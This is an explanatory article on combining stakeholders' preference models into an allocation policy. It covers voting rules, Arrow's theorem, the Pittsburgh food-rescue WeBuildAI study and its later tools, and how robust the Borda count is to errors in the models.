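# Combining stakeholders' preference models into one allocation policy

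## How individual judgments become one allocation policy

Some organisations repeatedly make similar decisions about who gets a scarce good. A food charity has to send each donation to one of hundreds of pantries and shelters, a transplant network has to offer each kidney to one patient, and a city has to choose which projects to fund. The people affected disagree about priorities. One wants the neediest recipient served first, while another cares more about how far a volunteer has to drive. They can't vote on every decision, so usually a dispatcher decides, or someone writes a formula once and the organisation keeps using it.

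Researchers have proposed asking each stakeholder (a person or organisation that the allocation affects, or that runs it) questions about made-up cases. A statistical program turns the answers into a preference model, a formula that predicts how that stakeholder would rank any set of options (the possible recipients or outcomes in a given decision). If a computer then predicts every stakeholder's vote on each new decision and counts the predicted votes, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) call the method virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

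The idea dates from 2017, when Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues published *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is mainly about how a machine could make moral decisions, but it briefly lists what a designer could do when people disagree. The designer could adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everybody shares, or let models of many people's moral values vote. Conitzer and colleagues also expected that combining many people's views would cancel out one person's odd moral mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but voting will not remove a prejudice that most of the group shares. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) developed the suggestion into a working procedure and tested it on self-driving cars' decisions.

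### From answers to a formula

The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The organisers choose the features, meaning the numbers that describe every option (how needy a recipient is, say, and how close to the donor).
2. Each stakeholder looks at pairs of options and picks the one that should get the good, typically a few dozen times.
3. A program fits one preference model to each person's answers.
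4. The organisers combine the models with an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's rankings or models into one.
5. The system applies the result to each new set of options as it comes in.

Choosing features is a substantive decision, because a consideration that the organisers leave off the list can't count directly, however many stakeholders care about it. For a kidney, the chance of rejection and the urgency of the case are obvious candidates, but Conitzer and colleagues wonder whether it should also matter that one patient has made a large donation to medical research. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that collective choices arise at every stage of building such a system, beginning with whether to build it. One of those choices is how much each stakeholder group should count, which they also want people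 to settle democratically.

The usual preference model is linear. Write an option as a list of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and give person $i$ a weight vector $\beta_i$, a list of numbers for how much each feature counts. The person's score for the option is then

$$s_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x = \beta_{i1}x_1 + \dots + \beta_{id}x_d,$$

and the model ranks options by score. Multiplying all of one person's weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone, so it is common to make the weights sum to one. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses weights of this kind to predict which options an absent voter would have approved, going by that voter's past approvals. The linear form is easy to fit and to read. It can't express a thought like "distance only matters once nobody is going hungry", unless the organisers add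 a feature for exactly that.

People also contradict themselves. A random utility model allows for this by adding a random error to each option's score in every comparison, and the person picks the option with the higher total. With normally distributed errors of variance ½ (the Thurstone–Mosteller model), the probability of choosing $x$ over $z$ is $\Phi(\beta_i \cdot (x - z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-t})$ instead. An option that scores one point higher than the other has an 84% chance of being chosen in the first model and 73% in the second. Fitting either model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. Because the size of the error is fixed, someone who answers very consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, even if both have the same priorities.

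Noothigattu and colleagues tested how many comparisons each voter needs to answer, using 20 simulated voters whose true preferences they knew. With ten features and five options per decision, the fitted models produced the same winner as the true preferences 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With twenty features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%, so more features require more comparisons for the same accuracy. These are best-case figures because the simulated voters' preferences followed the same kind of formula that the program was fitting.

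### Pooling, merging and voting

Projects differ in where the combining happens.

In pooling, the organisers combine everyone's answers into one dataset and fit a single model to it, without modelling each person separately. Noothigattu and colleagues say that a parallel study of kidney exchange did this, learning one set of society-wide weights with no explicit aggregation or vote.

In merging, each person gets a model, but the organisers combine the models into one fixed model before any decision comes up, for example by averaging the weight vectors. Noothigattu and colleagues did this because a self-driving car can't run a million models in the split second an emergency allows. They wanted the merged model to reproduce the average of everyone's predicted rankings but found no straightforward way to compute that, so they matched the average of everyone's scores instead, which the averaged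 weight vector does best. They proved that once a single Thurstone–Mosteller model stands for the whole group, the option it scores highest is an acceptable winner under practically every familiar voting rule, so the system can choose that option without holding a vote.

In virtual democracy proper, the individual models stay separate until a decision is needed. Each model then ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings into one decision. This takes more computing, and it requires someone to choose the voting rule openly.

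### Five people, three recipients

Three voting rules are enough to show how that choice affects the outcome. Plurality counts only each voter's first choice. Pairwise majority compares options two at a time by how many voters prefer each, and an option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. With $m$ options, the Borda count gives $m-1$ points to a voter's first choice, $m-2$ to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most total points wins.

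Suppose a donation can go to a pantry, a shelter or a school, each scored from 0 to 10 on two features, need and closeness. Three of the five stakeholders weight need at 0.2 and closeness at 0.8. The other two weight them at 0.6 and 0.4.

| Option | Need, closeness | Score for each of the three | Score for each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 10, 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Shelter | 7, 5 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
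| School | 0, 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

For example, Shelter's 5.4 is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5. By these scores, the three rank School first, then Shelter, then Pantry, and the two rank Shelter first, then Pantry, then School.

School wins under plurality, with three votes to Shelter's two. It also wins under pairwise majority, beating Shelter and Pantry by three to two each.

A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. School gets 3 × 2 = 6 points from the three and none from the two. Shelter gets 3 × 1 from the three and 2 × 2 from the two, for a total of 7. Pantry gets 2 × 1 = 2. Shelter wins, although everyone's preferences are unchanged.

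Merging the weights puts School back in first place. The average weight on need is (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for closeness. At those weights, School scores 6.4, Shelter 0.36 × 7 + 0.64 × 5 = 5.72, and Pantry 3.6.

In this example, pooling everyone's comparisons to fit one model gives a different result from merging individual models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem about a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to a whole population's comparisons. If the model can give each option any score, it ranks the options by their Borda scores, meaning how often a random person prefers the option to a random rival. Leaving out comparisons of an option with itself, these scores are 0.7 for Shelter, 0.6 for School and 0.2 for Pantry, which are the earlier points divided by ten. With only three options, two feature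 weights are enough to meet the theorem's condition. If each of the five people answers all three possible comparisons once, according to the rankings above, the pooled weights are about (0.44, 0.56) after rescaling. Shelter then wins with 5.88, against 5.59 for School and 4.41 for Pantry. Unlike the averaged weights, the pooled weights reflect only which options people chose, not how much each person cares about need.

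When there are more options than the features can fit, pooling has a worse problem. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a pooled linear model can rank one option below another even when every person prefers the first. The model fits all the comparisons with one set of weights, so numerous or lopsided comparisons can make it reverse a unanimous one. Averaging people's linear models avoids this because if everyone prefers $x$ to $z$, then $\beta_i \cdot (x - z)$ is positive for every person, and so is its average.

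Both School and Shelter are defensible choices. A majority prefers School to either rival, but two people out of five put it last, while nobody puts Shelter last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and note the classic complaint that this rewards bland options. The majority's case looks strong for a single delivery but weakens with repetition, because a majority that always agrees can win every time. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that a fixed 51% of voters would then control 100% of the decisions.

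The rules can disagree in larger elections too. In *Voting Rules*, lecture notes for a Harvard course, Procaccia and Singh (2026) construct an election with 100 voters and five options in which plurality, Borda, pairwise majority and instant runoff (which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes) produce four different winners from the same ballots.

In repeated allocation, the set of options keeps changing, and Borda can reverse its choice between two options when a third becomes unavailable. Suppose the pantry, which would have lost anyway, is closed today. School now gets three Borda points and Shelter two, so the donation goes to the school instead of the shelter. Noothigattu and colleagues worry about "glaringly inconsistent choices" of this sort, and show that applying Borda to a merged Thurstone–Mosteller model avoids them. With averaged weights, this is because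 an option's score doesn't depend on which other options are available.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has a different weakness, which does not show up in the example. The majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each stakeholder's are consistent. Suppose option A scores 10 on the first of three features, B scores 10 on the second, and C scores 10 on the third, with every other score 0. One stakeholder has weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ranks the options A, B, C. A second has (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and ranks them B, C, A. A third has (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three stakeholders prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

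In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is general. His theorem concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of a fixed set of options (ties allowed) and return a collective verdict on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
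- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the result puts $x$ strictly above $y$.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the result follows in every case, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the result orders $x$ and $y$ depends only on how individuals order $x$ and $y$.

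With more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

So anyone who lets models vote by ranking has to give something up. Pairwise majority gives up social ordering, as the cycle shows. Borda gives up independence. To see this in the delivery example, let the three School supporters move Pantry up to second place, above Shelter. School still has 6 points, but Shelter drops from 7 to 4 and Pantry rises to 5. School has overtaken Shelter although nobody has changed his or her view of School against Shelter. (The same gap invites people to misreport their rankings, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows to be a wider problem with voting rules.)

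The problem Arrow's theorem identifies probably extends to allocation systems, although the theorem covers one fixed set of options and an allocation system chooses from a new set every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if there is no good method for voting even once, there is presumably none that people can use repeatedly.

There are two ways around the theorem, and preference models are relevant to both. First, people's rankings may vary less freely than the theorem assumes. With only two features and weights that sum to one, the weight on need is enough to describe a stakeholder. If the stakeholders are ordered by that weight, the preference between any two options can switch at most once along the line. With an odd number of people, the majority therefore always agrees with the person in the middle, and a cycle is impossible. In the delivery example, the middle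 person is one of the three who favour closeness, which is why School won. Cycles can occur again with a third feature, as A, B and C show, and real systems generally use more than two.

The second way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings, as averaging weight vectors does. Averaging always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, makes nobody a dictator, and compares two options without reference to a third. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the inputs are numbers. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape the impossibility; the strengths must also be comparable between people.

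If stakeholders' weights are not on a common scale, the average can change even when nobody's ranking does. For example, if the weights of the two stakeholders who care more about need double from (0.6, 0.4) to (1.2, 0.8), their rankings don't change, but the average moves to (0.6, 0.8) and Shelter now beats School by 8.2 to 8. A fitted random utility model can produce such a difference unintentionally, because stakeholders who answer more consistently get larger weights. Making every vector sum to one, as in the original example, removes the effect. But that is a decision about how much say people get, and it gives a stakeholder who hardly minds where the food goes the same influence on the average as one who minds a great deal.

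## Food donations in Pittsburgh: models that vote on each delivery

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from donors such as grocery stores and caterers to pantries, shelters and other non-profits. When a donor calls, a dispatcher finds an organisation that will take the food, and a volunteer drives it over. The food is often close to its expiry date, so this has to happen quickly. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reported that one manager and an intern were making all the matches, sometimes several at once. Food often went to an organisation that the manager happened to remember, or to one that reliably picked up the phone.

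Two years later, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues reported in *WeBuildAI* that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, which nobody had planned. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and chose many of the recipients for convenience. The charity wanted software that would reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more evenly.

It was less clear what the software should aim for. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but it favours organisations in wealthier areas, where donors often are. Sending it to the neediest recipient means longer drives, which makes it harder for staff to find volunteers. Lee and colleagues asked the stakeholders to decide how to weigh distance against need. Over a year, they built a preference model for each participant and wrote a program that counts the models' votes on every donation, which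 is virtual democracy in the strict sense.

### Building the models

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted people roughly in the order they replied, while aiming for variety and taking at most eight per group. All three employees who oversaw the matching took part. This produced 23 models, including one made jointly by a couple who volunteer together. Participants earned $10 an hour. Fifteen completed every individual session, and the other eight dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed.

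The eight features came from the 2017 interviews. One is the volunteer's travel time. Four describe the recipient's need: how many clients it serves, and the median income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. Two describe the recipient's donation history: the weeks since its last donation and the number it got in the past three months. The eighth is whether the food is common (bread or produce) or less common (meat, dairy or prepared meals).

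Lee and colleagues kept the considerations that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out how fast a recipient can hand out food, although interviewees had mentioned it. They also left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might prompt assumptions about clients' race, sex or age. That is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents participants from telling the system that they think shelters should come before pantries.

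In the first session, each participant spent an hour choosing between pairs of made-up recipients, 40 to 50 pairs in all, and explained the choices aloud. A program then fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to the answers. The type of food depends on the donation, not the recipient, so it cancels out when a linear model compares two recipients. So for participants who cared about food type, the researchers fitted two models, one for common food and one for the rest.

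Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a linear model can't represent because it gives size a single weight. The researchers tried adding squared features, which matched the shape of these preferences better but predicted slightly fewer choices correctly. They attributed this to having only a few dozen answers, too few to estimate so many weights.

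In the second session, each participant wrote a formula that gave points to different levels of each feature, tried it on three to five pairs, and adjusted it. This let them include steps and exceptions, and it made some of them think harder. One volunteer (V1 in the study) had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones in the first session, but decided while writing the formula that size shouldn't matter. Afterwards, 13 people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the program could refit their learned models.

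### Which model speaks for the person

Before the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, the same for everyone, which the researchers used to test both kinds of model. Across the 14 people with results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the answers and the hand-written ones 78%. The learned model did better for ten people and worse for three, with one tie. The learned model of R5, who works at a food pantry, got 94% right, while that of V5, a volunteer, got 56%, barely better than chance. V5's hand-written rule got 80%.

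The comparison is slightly biased toward the learned models. For many participants, the learned model was the more recent one, so it was closer to their views at the time of the test. The test also used the same task the learned models were trained on. Separately, with 50 questions, chance alone can move one person's score by ten points in either direction.

The researchers then showed each person both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the two disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. Many chose it because it matched their current thinking, and others found its weighting more finely graded than their own stepwise rules. Of the five who chose the hand-written rule, four said it better handled the features they cared about and ignored the ones they didn't. A learned model might, for instance, give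 steadily more weight to larger organisations when the person didn't want that.

The fifth, R2, directs a shelter and food pantry. He chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and his learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust the answers he had given case by case. If he is right, the 90% measures how well a program copied judgments he rejects. Preference models are usually tested by their accuracy on fresh comparisons, but that test can't show whether he is right, because the person's answers are assumed to be correct.

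F3, one of the charity's employees, had the opposite reaction to a similar conflict. Comparing pairs made her think of the daily work, and the model learned from her answers gave the most weight to travel time and the last donation. When she wrote a rule, income and poverty mattered more. She found the rule appealing as an ideal but chose the learned model because it fitted what mattered in practice. An organisation that used only one method would never notice this difference, and its choice of method could shift the final policy towards need or convenience.

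The owners of eight of the 23 models left before this check in the third session, so nobody asked them whether they agreed with their models. Lee and colleagues used the learned models for these people. On average, those models correctly predicted 82% of the answers held back from the fitting, so they weren't noticeably worse than the other models.

### How many votes each model gets

The researchers combined the models with a Borda count, partly because some of them had proved that it tolerates errors in predicted votes. They also asked participants whether every stakeholder should count equally, and all but one said that the weight should depend on a person's role. Thirteen of 15 gave the most weight to the staff, who run the operation and see all of it. Fourteen of 15 put the donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

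Averaging these answers gave each group its share of 100 votes, which the researchers divided evenly among the group's models.

| Group | Models | Finished every session | Share of votes | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 5 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 5 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 2 | 11% | 1.8 |

With $m$ recipients able to take a donation, let $r_i(x)$ be the position of recipient $x$ in the ranking from model $i$, and $w_i$ that model's number of votes. The score of $x$ is

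$$B(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(m - r_i(x)).$$

Because the votes add up to 100, this equals 100 times the difference between $m$ and the weighted average position of $x$, so the recipient with the best average position ranks first.

The weights matter a good deal. Suppose all three staff models rank one pantry 20 positions above another. To reverse that, the other 20 models would have to rank the first pantry more than 17 positions below the second on average, weighted by their votes. If every model had one vote, an average of just over three positions would be enough. The staff models can't outvote all the others combined, but when the three agree and the other 20 are divided, the staff models will decide many close cases.

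The stakeholders chose this arrangement, as Bachmann and colleagues recommend, which counts in the method's favour. However, the 15 people who set the weights included all three employees and only two of the six donors, and the rest were answering questions from researchers who worked with the charity. Recipient organisations that depend on the charity for food may be less likely to criticise its influence.

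The participants' approval of the Borda count is weaker evidence. Five liked that every organisation gets a score, and four called the method democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, and R2 accepted the method because he didn't know what else one would do. The participants never saw another method, such as pairwise majority, applied to the same donation.

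### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues ran the system on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from 169 donors between March and August 2018, with 380 eligible recipients. For each donation, the program removed recipients that didn't take that type of food or weren't open long enough that day. It then ranked the rest and assigned the donation to the top-ranked one. The researchers compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices and with a program that picked recipients at random.

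The Gini index measures how unevenly donations are spread. It is 0 when every organisation gets the same number and 100 when one organisation gets them all. The index was 68 when dispatchers chose the recipients, 42 with the voting system and 32 with random choice. Random choice doesn't reach 0 because of luck and because some recipients are open less or accept less, so 32 is probably close to the lowest possible figure. The voting system closed about 70% of the gap between the dispatchers and random choice.

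| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median neighbourhood poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median neighbourhood income | $42,255 | $40,275 |

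The staff had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but in the simulation the drives got shorter. Dispatchers had been choosing among the organisations they could remember, without carefully weighing distance against need. The program checked every organisation that was open, so it could often find one that was both closer and overdue for a donation.

The effects on poverty and income are smaller. The median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods shifted by only about three percentage points, and median income by $2,000. Still, the system sent clearly more food to areas where about half the residents are poor, whereas the dispatchers' choices had mirrored the mix of recipients on the charity's list. These figures describe neighbourhoods, so they don't show how poor the people who ate the food were.

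There is reason to discount the comparison with the dispatchers, because the program's first choice always gets the food in the simulation, whereas the dispatchers' record includes all the refusals and unanswered calls. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes dispatchers at the same charity phoning one recipient after another until someone accepts. Of 4,574 deliveries the paper examined from March 2018 to May 2019, 672, about one in seven, were never claimed by a volunteer. If the program had had to deal with these problems, its allocations would probably have shown some of the same unevenness as the dispatchers' record.

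The Gini index also counts donations per organisation, regardless of how many people each one serves. Among the study's participants, one after-school programme served 20 children a month and one pantry served 500 people. Giving both the same number of carloads would improve the index, but the researchers define equity as giving more to those with greater need.

A more basic gap is that Lee and colleagues didn't compare the voting system with a simple formula. Two of the eight features record how long a recipient has waited and how much it has received, so any sensible rule that includes them will spread the food around. A program that ranked recipients by distance and time since their last donation, without any input from stakeholders, might have done about as well on the Gini index. The simulation shows that the voting system did better than hurried dispatchers, but it doesn't show how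 much of the improvement came from the votes.

### What the participants made of it

In the last individual session, participants saw their own model beside the average model of each group, and then tried the tool that dispatchers would use. It lists the twelve highest-scoring recipients for a donation. For each recipient, it shows the Borda score and the average rank within each stakeholder group, and highlights any feature on which the recipient is in the top tenth. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

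The list of twelve recipients often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices too. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options, which was evidently not what people expected to see.

Participants otherwise reacted warmly. Everyone said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. V3, a volunteer, called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight participants felt more sympathy for the charity afterwards, some because they had experienced how hard the choices are. Seeing that the groups shared basic priorities also reassured eight participants. All the group models favoured needier recipients and put distance among the top three features.

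Employees also learned from the models that they had been following different policies, some favouring medium-sized recipients and some large ones. They had assumed that volunteers care most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that only some do. F2, an employee, suspected that the charity had been hearing mainly from those who complain. An organisation could get these benefits without the voting, by building the models and then deciding in the ordinary way.

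V6, a volunteer in her twenties, reacted differently. She cared most about food access, income and poverty, and she saw that the staff gave these little weight compared with travel time and the date of the last donation. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had made it, but she trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether the others had put as much effort into their models as she had. She was only one of 15 participants, but her reaction suggests that showing people each other's priorities, which reassures them when the priorities match, can reduce trust when they differ.

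Nearly all the participants wanted a human to make the final decision. They thought a dispatcher would know things that no database holds, such as which place loves peaches and bakes pies with them. V6 also liked the human check, even though it would be done by the staff whose priorities had disappointed her. She hoped the staff would reconsider when they saw the other groups' rankings on the screen. F3 said she might use those rankings to break a tie between two similar recipients. The stakeholders' votes are therefore advisory, and the dispatcher decides how much weight to give them on a given day.

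The interviews are weak evidence of perceived legitimacy, meaning people's belief that a decision was made in a rightful way and should stand even when they lose. The participants had volunteered, and all but one were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects the volunteers and non-profit staff in Pittsburgh. The people who eat the food had no models. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the researchers reasoned that clients know little about how food reaches a pantry, and because the charity had no contact details for them. But reaching a few clients was possible, since the 2017 study had interviewed five.

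The study also had no comparison group, and the participants had spent hours with friendly researchers who were paying them and asking for their opinions. D2, who manages dining at a school, said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A charity that installed the finished software would not gain trust this way.

Most importantly, the models' rankings had no real consequences for participants. No pantry lost a regular delivery because of them, and no volunteer drove further. Other experiments have tested acceptance among people who lose out, but this study did not.

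### What the charity uses now

As far as published accounts show, the voting system never chose a recipient for a real delivery. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy it next and had already built it into the charity's software, where it took about five seconds per donation on past records. But in 2020 Shi and colleagues, one of whom worked at the charity, wrote that dispatchers were still choosing whom to phone from experience. *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Kahng (2021), one of the WeBuildAI researchers, lists deployment as the next step, though in wording carried over from 2019. *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture by Procaccia (2026), another of the researchers, still presents the simulation on past donations and no field results.

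A simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, did go into service on Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities in other cities use. In October 2023 the platform added a searchable map of recipient organisations, and Food Rescue Hero announced that it was working on a way to recommend recipients, using outside data as well as its own. Suggested Nonprofits became widely available in 2024. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces it to the partnership with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of the WeBuildAI study. The software first removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation in a while, but a dispatcher still chooses who gets the food.

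The description includes no stakeholder models and no votes. The research helped to choose the features, and the platform's developers apparently set the ranking themselves. Recipients move up the list based on distance and time since their last donation, the two features that the charity's staff had weighted most heavily in 2019. Food insecurity, which is close to what V6 cared about most, is not used. The stated reason is that the data have gaps in some of the areas where the platform operates, so using them would help some charities and not others. The tool looks more like the staff's average model than like the compromise among four groups.

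The voting system does seem to spread donations more widely. Food Rescue Hero reported in its review of 2024 that more donations were going to organisations that had previously received few. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, writing as the platform's director of partner success, says that recipients in the lowest quarter have doubled their number of deliveries since the launch, but she gives no method. Organisations selected because they received very little will tend to receive more later in any case, and going from one delivery to two counts as doubling. The figure is therefore encouraging but can't be compared with the Gini index of 42.

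The charity is willing to use algorithms for other tasks. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that 412 Food Rescue adopted recommendations on when to notify volunteers and when a dispatcher should step in. In a randomised trial, a second program, which picks the volunteers most likely to accept a given delivery, significantly raised the share of deliveries that volunteers claimed. Everyone involved wants more deliveries claimed, so there is no need to decide whose priorities should win.

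Alexandros Psomas, another of the WeBuildAI researchers, later helped to automate a similar service in Indiana, again without modelling any stakeholders. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the platform, which went live in April 2024 and matches truck drivers carrying rejected loads with food banks. It considers only two food banks, the one nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination. The load goes to whichever has the lower $w_f/N_f$, where $w_f$ is the value of the food that food bank $f$ has received so far and $N_f$ is the number of people in need it serves. A food bank can decline by text message, and after five refusals a human takes over.

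This rule has guarantees that the Pittsburgh system lacks. No driver travels more than three times the length of the shortest route through a food bank, and if loads arise roughly in proportion to need, the amounts received per person even out over time. Mertzanidis and colleagues also prove that no method can promise drivers a limit below three in every case and still guarantee a meaningful degree of fairness. In simulations for Indiana, drivers went only 12% out of their way on average. The fairness measure is food per person in need, which avoids the problem with counting carloads per organisation. But the researchers chose to define fairness as equal food per person, and a food bank that disagrees can turn down a load but has no vote on the rule.

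## Which voting rule tolerates errors in the models

The Pittsburgh system uses models to predict how stakeholders would rank the recipients, and counts those predictions as votes. The models are sometimes wrong, so the count could choose a recipient that the stakeholders would not have chosen. But a few wrong predictions need not change the result, and some voting rules may tolerate them better than others. Kahng and colleagues therefore asked which rule is likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They recommended the Borda count, and their reasons are partly convincing.

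The question assumes that each person has one true ranking, although people sometimes answer the same comparison differently on another day.

### A model of prediction errors

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite order. If the true ranking is a, b, c, d and the prediction is a, c, d, b, the distance is 2, because b has dropped below c and d.

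The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, makes a ranking exponentially less likely the further it is from the true one. If $d(\sigma,\sigma^*)$ is the distance between a ranking $\sigma$ and the true ranking $\sigma^*$, then

$$\Pr[\sigma] = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. Near 0 the true ranking is almost certain, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely. With three options and $\phi = 0.5$, the true ranking has a probability of 38%, each ranking one swap away has 19%, and the complete reversal has 5%.

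Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to voters who are all trying to perceive one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead give each voter their own true ranking and draw the predicted ranking from a Mallows distribution around it. Differences between the true rankings are then real disagreements, and the noise represents only the program's mistakes.

The organisers don't know $\phi$, but they can measure a model's accuracy $p$, the share of comparisons it predicts correctly. Kahng and colleagues put $p$ at about 0.9 for the food-rescue models. In the Mallows model, two neighbouring options keep their true order with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, so it is tempting to set this equal to 0.9, which gives $\phi = 1/9$. With so little noise, however, a model would almost never reverse two options 30 positions apart, which seems too optimistic. The researchers therefore suppose that the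 measured accuracy refers to a voter's top option and the one in position $k$, and prove that

$$p = \frac{k}{1-\phi^{k}} - \frac{k-1}{1-\phi^{k-1}}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, this gives $\phi \approx 0.11$ when $k = 2$, 0.71 when $k = 10$ and 0.85 when $k = 20$. Rankings can therefore be very noisy at the same accuracy if the test pairs were easy to tell apart. Nobody knows the right $k$, which the researchers treat as a stand-in for how hard the test questions were. The 0.9 may also be too high, since the learned models in Pittsburgh predicted an average of 83% of new comparisons correctly. With $k = 10$, that would raise $\phi$ to 0.78.

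### Why wide Borda gaps survive

Let $\bar B^*(x)$ be the average number of Borda points that option $x$ gets per voter on the true rankings, and $\bar B(x)$ the average on the predicted ones. The main theorem holds for any accuracy $p$ above ½ and any $\varepsilon$ above 0. There is a constant $T$, depending only on $p$ and $\varepsilon$, such that if $s \ge T\,k\log k$ and

$$\bar B^*(x) \ge \bar B^*(y) + 2s, \quad\text{then}\quad \Pr\big[\bar B(x) > \bar B(y)\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon^{n},$$

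where $n$ is the number of voters. In words, if one option is far enough ahead of another on the true rankings, the chance that prediction errors swap them falls exponentially as voters are added.

The proof starts with a single voter. Under the Mallows model, the chance that an option lands at least $s$ positions too low is at most $\phi^s/(1-\phi)$. For the option's average score to fall by $s$, the drops across all voters have to add up to $ns$ positions. The voters' errors are independent, so the probability of any particular set of drops is a product of small numbers. There are many ways to divide the drops among the voters, but $\phi^s$ shrinks faster than the number of ways grows, so for a large enough $s$ the total probability is tiny. The same argument limits how far the weaker option can rise. With a gap of $2s$, the two can't swap unless one of them moves by at least $s$, and so

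$$\Pr[\text{swap}] \le 2\left(\frac{2e\,(n+ns-1)}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\phi^{s}}{1-\phi}\right)^{n}.$$

With 23 equally weighted voters, $p = 0.9$ and $k = 10$, this bound is below one in a thousand for two options 38 points apart on average. At 34 points apart, it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A gap of 38 is a reasonable requirement on a list of 380 recipients, since it is a tenth of the list. But two recipients picked at random are about 127 positions apart on average. If the test pairs were that far apart, the bound would require a gap of more than 900 points, but the largest possible gap is 379. Unequal votes also weaken the averaging. With Pittsburgh's weights, 23 models cancel out independent errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted ones would.

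The bound is loose, so the simulations give a better idea of what happens in practice. Kahng and colleagues generated true rankings of 40 options for 100 voters, added Mallows noise, and recorded how often Borda swapped each pair. In one version the true rankings clustered around a common order, and in two others 30% or 50% of the voters clustered around the reverse order. With a common order, Borda swapped no pairs at $\phi = 0.3$ or below, and at 0.4 it swapped even the closest pairs less than 1% of the time. At 0.8 it swapped the closest pairs about 40% of the time. In every version the error rate fell quickly as the gap grew.

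The noisier runs are more relevant to real systems. At $\phi = 0.8$, a model correctly orders two options that are 13 positions apart 89% of the time. In a list of 40, two options are 13 or 14 positions apart on average. The low-noise runs were also easy because the researchers used the same $\phi$ to set how much the voters' true rankings varied within a cluster.

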